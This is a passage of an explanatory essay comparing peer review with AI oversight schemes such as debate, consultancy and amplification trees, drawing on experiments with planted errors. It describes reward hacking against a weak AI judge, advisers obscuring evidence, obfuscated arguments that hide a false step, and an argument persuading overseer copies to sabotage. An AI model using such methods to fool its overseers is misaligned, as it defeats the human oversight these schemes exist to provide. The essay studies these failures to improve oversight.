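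Another kind of help is a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Recent results conflict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on people's judgments of debates about who was guilty in a mystery story they had not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better outcome for human judges, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments about a sentence, the arguments neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because the raters ignored both.

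### How this differs from refereeing

These tasks were much smaller than a referee's. The summaries were at most a paragraph long, the longest program had 528 lines, and Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of reviewers who believed that some code was AI-written, reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. A referee has to keep track of a whole paper and compare parts that may be many pages apart. Without help, Saunders and colleagues' labelers caught 27% of errors, about the same as the referees in the *BMJ* training trial, even though the smaller tasks alone would lead us to expect paid checkers to catch a larger share than referees do.

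The checkers were also paid, and most of them only had to judge the work in front of them. Referees are usually unpaid and also have to consider whether a paper is original or important. But referees are chosen because they know the subject, whereas a contractor may not know the software library a program uses.

Referees rarely learn what they missed, but these researchers knew the right answers and could tell participants how they had done. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks before they started the last three. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a similar idea for teaching, in which students get AI-written code with deliberate bugs and then receive feedback.

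Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than they would be in the output of a good AI system. In Dong and colleagues' main comparison, 26 scores were false and 80 were correct. Raters objected to 44% of the false scores and 10% of the correct ones, so more than half of their objections were justified. If only 20 scores in 1,000 were false, the same raters would object to about nine false scores and 98 correct ones. Someone would have to check all of these objections, and only about one in 12 would be justified.

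## Where does the comparison between referees and overseers in an amplification tree hold, and where does it fail?

A referee works alone on a whole paper, while an overseer in an amplification tree handles part of a question and relies on copies of themselves for the rest. Nobody can copy a person, so in practice AI models would have to imitate one. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the procedure in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). You train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then let the person pass parts of larger tasks to it. You then train another model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and repeat, so that each new model imitates a deeper tree. The models would presumably also learn to miss whatever the person regularly misses.

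### One trial report, split into parts

Suppose someone asks Hugh, the man in Christiano's account of HCH, whether the report of a painkiller trial supports its conclusion that the drug relieves pain for a whole day. Hugh sends three questions to copies of himself, each with the relevant part of the report:

- Could the people running the trial have influenced who got the drug?
- Do the percentages in the results table match the numbers of patients?
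- Did any patients drop out, and could that have changed the result?

The copy who gets the table passes each of its 20 rows to a new copy. One of these works out that 18 of 60 patients is 30%, not the 40% printed in the report, and the correction goes back up to Hugh. He reads the three answers and makes his decision.

Now suppose that an experimenter had planted five errors in the report.

| Planted error | What happens to it |
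|---|---|
| The hospital gave the drug to everyone admitted on an odd date | The copy checking randomisation probably reports it |
| 18 of 60 patients appears as 40% | A copy reports it, and Hugh decides whether it matters |
| The methods section lists 120 patients and the table 112, but the text states that nobody dropped out | Lost, unless one copy receives all three passages |
| The trial measured pain for only two hours | Lost, because Hugh asked nobody to compare this with the conclusion |
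| The author invented 30 of the patients | Lost, because no copy has the patients' records |

An error gets through if Hugh asks nobody about it, if the copy he asks misses it, or if he ignores a right answer. Earlier experiments give some idea of how often each happens. Most referees of the migraine paper failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions, so Hugh could easily forget to ask. Junior researchers answering COBPeer's questions, which came from an expert guideline, flagged 84% of the inadequate items. Editors combine reports as Hugh combines answers, and in Bohannon's test they accepted 16 of the 36 papers in which a reviewer had named a scientific flaw.

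These three chances multiply. If Hugh asks the right question 90% of the time, a copy notices the error 84% of the time, and Hugh acts on the answer 90% of the time, he catches 68% of errors (0.9 × 0.84 × 0.9). The two 90% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates in a tree.

The closest experiment is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model GPT-5-mini split questions into parts, gave people the parts the model was unsure about, and had the model combine the answers. This method was more accurate than people who answered whole questions without help, by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It was no more accurate on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect this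 is because the parts were about the content of a conversation, so nobody had to consider whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each figure comes from about 30 questions at most, but the deception result is the same kind of loss as the two-hour measurement in Hugh's trial.

Christiano expects some losses of this kind. In *Universality and security amplification*, he gives the example of translating a French sentence without letting any translator see all of it. The translation will be worse, and after enough splitting the group may know no French and have to look up each word in a dictionary. He proposes splitting tasks anyway, provided that the group can still reason its way to good answers by using outside sources. We don't yet know whether it can, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is still unknown which tasks can usefully be split.

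### Narrower questions

An overseer who is asked a narrow question is more reliable than a referee on the points that question covers. The best evidence is the COBPeer result, in which junior researchers flagged far more of the same items than ordinary referees had. A short task isn't enough by itself, since labelers who looked for any fault in a summary of a paragraph or less found only 27% of the planted flaws. The junior researchers probably did better because they knew what to look for.

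People who are asked a narrow question are also less likely to notice anything else, like the radiologists who missed a breast mass because they were looking for lung nodules. The tree therefore depends much more than peer review does on the people who write the questions.

Making judges list the evidence before they decide doesn't always improve their judgment. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four AI judges that often decided a claim was true or false when the evidence conflicted. When the judges first had to list the evidence on each side, they corrected at most about half of these mistakes. In one comparison, the change removed 17 unjustified verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict, so the judge had mainly become more likely to report a conflict.

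### Further questions, and time to ask them

Hugh can ask a copy what it meant, or send it back to check something. A referee has to put questions to the author through an editor and wait for the next round. Being able to ask directly should make Hugh more reliable, but no experiment on referees has measured how much asking helps. The episodes suggest that the benefit depends on who answers. Two simple questions might have exposed Schön, whereas the dog-park authors answered their referees with further fabrications.

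A copy of Hugh has no motive to deceive him, but a trained model might learn to. Researchers have studied this risk in "consultancy", in which a judge questions one adviser who argues for an answer that may be wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse in consultancy than in debate, at least when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people rather than AIs, many of the judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

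An AI company can also pay overseers, train them and give them as long as they need. The earlier results suggest this would make them slightly more reliable than referees. Training *BMJ* referees helped only a little, as did giving readers of the contradictory trial report more time. OpenAI's paid contractors still found fewer inserted bugs than the models did.

Choosing people carefully may help more. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people judged debates about physics problems. Workers hired online judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only those who answered all five questions on a short reasoning test correctly. Journals can't be so selective when they struggle to find referees.

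### Evidence and audits

An AI system's work is usually on a computer, so an overseer can often run the code or open the files that a referee would never receive. This should make the overseer more reliable, as patients' records did for Carlisle, although having Stapel's data did not help his co-authors. AI judges can also go wrong despite having the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had finished its task. They still changed some of their verdicts when told that an expert had reached the opposite one. The two Anthropic models did this more often when they had investigated more. In a tree, everyone who combines answers starts with somebody else's verdict, so this weakness could matter at every level.

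Splitting the work can also hide evidence that shows only when the pieces are compared. Carlisle found duplicated blocks of data by sorting all 536 rows of a spreadsheet. If Hugh had given one row each to 536 copies of himself, every copy could have checked its row perfectly without finding the duplication. Hugh would have needed to ask whether any rows matched.

Overseers should also benefit if a supervisor slips questions with known answers into their work and tells them what they missed. This kind of feedback seemed to help people find hidden defects in an agent's code, but journals rarely give it to referees.

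An audit can also show in advance which overseers to avoid. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had AI judges solve programming tasks before judging other solutions. An expensive model solved one task in only one of three attempts, and it praised a bug based on the same misconception that had caused its own failures. A cheaper model solved the task all three times and wasn't fooled by the bug. The check cost 3 pence for the cheaper model and about 15 pence for the other. People choosing an overseer need to test it on the task itself, because the stronger model may not be the better judge.

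Christiano proposes much larger audits than any done on referees. He estimates that ten people, each testing a new question every 30 seconds, could together get through about two million a year, and that looking for tricky questions would find failures 10 to 1,000 times as often as testing random ones. He therefore thinks it would be easy to learn whether 100 million random questions include one that makes a careful overseer fail badly. If none did, the true rate of such failures would very probably be below three in 100 million. No experiment on referees has been nearly that precise. But testers can recognise a failure only if they know how the overseer should have behaved, and the rate applies only to random questions.

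### Inputs that were chosen because they fool people

Most authors are honest, so the errors a referee sees are mostly accidents. An AI system in training is rewarded when the overseer approves of its answer, so mistakes the overseer misses earn as much reward as correct answers, and training makes them more common. This makes the overseer less reliable than a referee with an honest author. The nearest parallel in publishing is an author who learns from referees' comments what to change, as the grievance-studies authors did over about a year, though training can involve far more attempts.

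*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker AI judge scored the answers of a stronger model that was learning to solve mathematics problems. (RLAIF is training that uses an AI's judgments as the reward.) The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training. According to their summary, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. So the judge was fairly reliable at the start and became less reliable because the model learned what the judge would accept.

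When a second AI argued about the answers in front of the judge, both scores and accuracy went up. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a similar problem when a system generates many answers and picks the one a judge likes best, and finds that more rounds of debate reduce it. These judges were AI models, and the tasks had definite answers. The results might not hold for people judging research, where a plausible argument is harder to tell from a sound one.

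No planted-error trial on referees measured this effect, because the experimenters wrote the errors once and did not rewrite them to get past a particular referee.

### Ten copies of one person

Christiano distinguishes two kinds of failure, one of which is random, meaning that the person would do better on another day. He calls making a group more dependable than its members "reliability amplification", and suggests having three copies of the person discuss a question, propose answers and vote. If each copy fails at random 1% of the time, at least two of the three fail on the same question about 0.03% of the time. This assumes that a copy who fails can't talk the others into agreeing.

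Other failures happen in every copy. Christiano's example is a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies read it, all ten will turn against the group. He is concerned with people who stop cooperating, but every copy will also miss an error that Hugh never notices. Suppose Hugh fails on 1% of questions, with half of those failures due to chance and half due to questions that would fool every copy. Voting removes nearly all the chance failures but none of the others, so the failure rate drops only to about 0.5%.

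Copies of one person are therefore less useful than the same number of different referees, who may have different blind spots. For example, one NeurIPS committee accepted four papers that another found fatally flawed, and a copy of the first committee might well have accepted them again.

Christiano's answer to repeatable failures is "security amplification", which means building a group that is harder to fool than any of its members. He hopes to do this by splitting a question until no copy ever sees enough of it to be fooled. This requires the pieces to be simpler than the original. To measure simplicity, he imagines Hugh making up questions at random and calls a question simple if Hugh is likely to come up with it:

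```
complexity of a question Q = −log (chance that Hugh would make up Q)
```

Half the time, Hugh makes up a question by inventing a larger one and choosing one of its N parts. A part that could belong to many questions is therefore more likely to come up than any one of them. Christiano shows that the part is simpler than the original if the original accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions the part could have come from. If Hugh splits a question into 16 parts, someone who sees one part should have no more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. "Is 18 of 60 equal to 40%?" easily passes this test because it could come from thousands of reports.

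The referee experiments give some support to the idea that giving each overseer a narrow task reduces bias. Referees reported fewer planted errors when they read that a treatment had worked. A copy who checks one percentage doesn't know whether the treatment worked and wouldn't see flattery like Sokal's, so neither can affect the answer.

But the copies at the bottom still need to be safe, and Christiano writes that his own measure of complexity can't be the right one. He would feel fairly safe if the simple questions were as common as one in 10⁸ and unsafe if they were one in 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where between the two the danger begins. The method also increases the risk of missing errors that nobody can see without reading the whole paper, so guarding against persuasive text may mean missing contradictions.

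### Answers that people use at once

Readers can notice errors that referees missed after a paper is published, as Sohn and McEuen did with Schön's graphs. In the tree, Hugh uses a copy's answer immediately, and whoever asked Hugh sees only his conclusion. Unless somebody keeps and rereads the intermediate answers, nobody can find the mistakes in them later. This makes the tree less reliable than science as a whole, particularly since a tree with millions of answers is likely to contain even a rare failure.

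The difference is smaller than it sounds, because later correction is often slow, as it was for Stapel's papers. Designers could also store every answer in a tree and have other people check a sample. None of the experiments described earlier compares the two.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

A referee who reads the right passage can usually recognise a planted error. Barnes and Christiano found errors that were harder to locate. In their debates, two people argued for different answers to a physics problem by splitting their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, until a judge who knew less physics could decide one of them. This was meant to let an honest debater lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument. But a dishonest debater could often construct what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew was wrong although neither could tell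 which step was false.

They use logic to show how such an argument works. Suppose you want to defend a false claim, F. You choose an unrelated statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and argue that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false. If A is false, the first step is false. If A is true, the second step is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Your opponent knows that one step is wrong, but not which. You can defend each step in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives you four steps, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random has a one in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

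An honest argument can look the same from outside. It may also be long and need every step, and the dishonest debater can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The only difference is that the honest argument's steps are all true, while the dishonest argument's are nearly all true. In one pair of honest physics arguments, less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

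The problem also affects amplification trees. In a comment on the post, Barnes explains that Hugh might split a question into parts that his copies can't answer. A tree that goes wrong this way may look like one that gets the right answer, and you can't always tell them apart without checking every part. Having each copy read better would not solve this. Hugh's trial report is a much easier case, because each part has an answer somebody could work out.

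### Attempts to solve it

One response is to have the AI write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses the example of an AI combining studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI records every step, including its guess at how an expert would judge each study's quality. A second AI disputes one step, and a person checks only that step. The honest AI can win without much more work than the original task took. But if the AI relied on shortcuts that no person would understand, the full argument may be far too long to write out, and using larger steps to save time brings the original problem back.

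*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. One AI, Alice, splits a claim into parts, and another, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to pick a part where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins. In the paper's example, Bob can't find a bug in a large piece of code that Alice has written, but he can still give her claims low probabilities until she provides enough tests to show that the code works.

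Bob can also defeat a true argument if small changes in his estimates would overturn its conclusion. The method errs on the side of rejecting such arguments, which makes it safer but less useful. The main theorem in an early version of the paper had an error in how it defined this kind of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain more simply which arguments can work. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob might have to check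 all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, and Alice loses.

If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts and there are three levels, the tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Each attempt gives Bob at least a one in 64 (1/4³) chance of reaching a false one, so 300 attempts would expose her more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer attempts if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions, without using any information about how people reach them.

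A favourable verdict on a single trial is closer to the case of 50 papers. If the conclusion depends on 40 checks all being right and one is wrong, re-examining one at random finds the error only one time in 40. Bob could reasonably object to almost any argument that the paper is entirely sound. Arguing that a paper is flawed is much easier, because one good example is enough.

Researchers have only begun to test whether AI systems learn to argue honestly under such rules. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained one model to play Alice and another to play Bob, and found that neither learned to reason truthfully. They blame the training process as well as the models' small size, but the models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better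 than consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was already good enough.

Another difficulty, raised in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, is that these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. If 66 papers use the same faulty data set, they shouldn't count as 66 separate reasons to believe a claim.

### A weak base, or an unfair test?

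People who distrust human oversight can make a good case from these episodes. Experts missed most of the serious errors in trials at two medical journals. All these oversight schemes eventually rely on a person's judgment, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out. If that person has a consistent blind spot, a system trained on their answers will learn it. Li and colleagues' proof treats human judgments as the standard of truth, so it gives no protection against an error that people would approve. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* says explicitly that a good design has to remain safe when people are systematically wrong, as well as when they are inconsistent.

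Earlier successes may also be misleading. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses work in which simple methods seemed to help people oversee AI, and finds that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Defenders of amplification can reply that nobody proposes to build what these experiments tested. The referees were busy volunteers with little reason to list every fault, and they usually gave the right verdict anyway. UK AISI, a British government institute, describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. On this view, a referee's catch rate is the wrong measure of an amplification tree, because the tree is meant to give people easier problems than referees face.

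Part of that reply is convincing. The COBPeer researchers got much better results from inexperienced people by changing the task, so the low catch rates are not a fixed limit on human judgment. But haste and lack of pay don't explain why OpenAI's paid labelers, who had no time limit, did no better on short summaries. The labelers had an open-ended task, like a referee's, and so will the person at the top of a tree, who has to decide what to ask before anyone can answer a narrow question. The referee experiments are most relevant to that person and less relevant to the copies who check one percentage each. The experiments don't test how either kind of overseer would cope with answers that training has selected to get past them.
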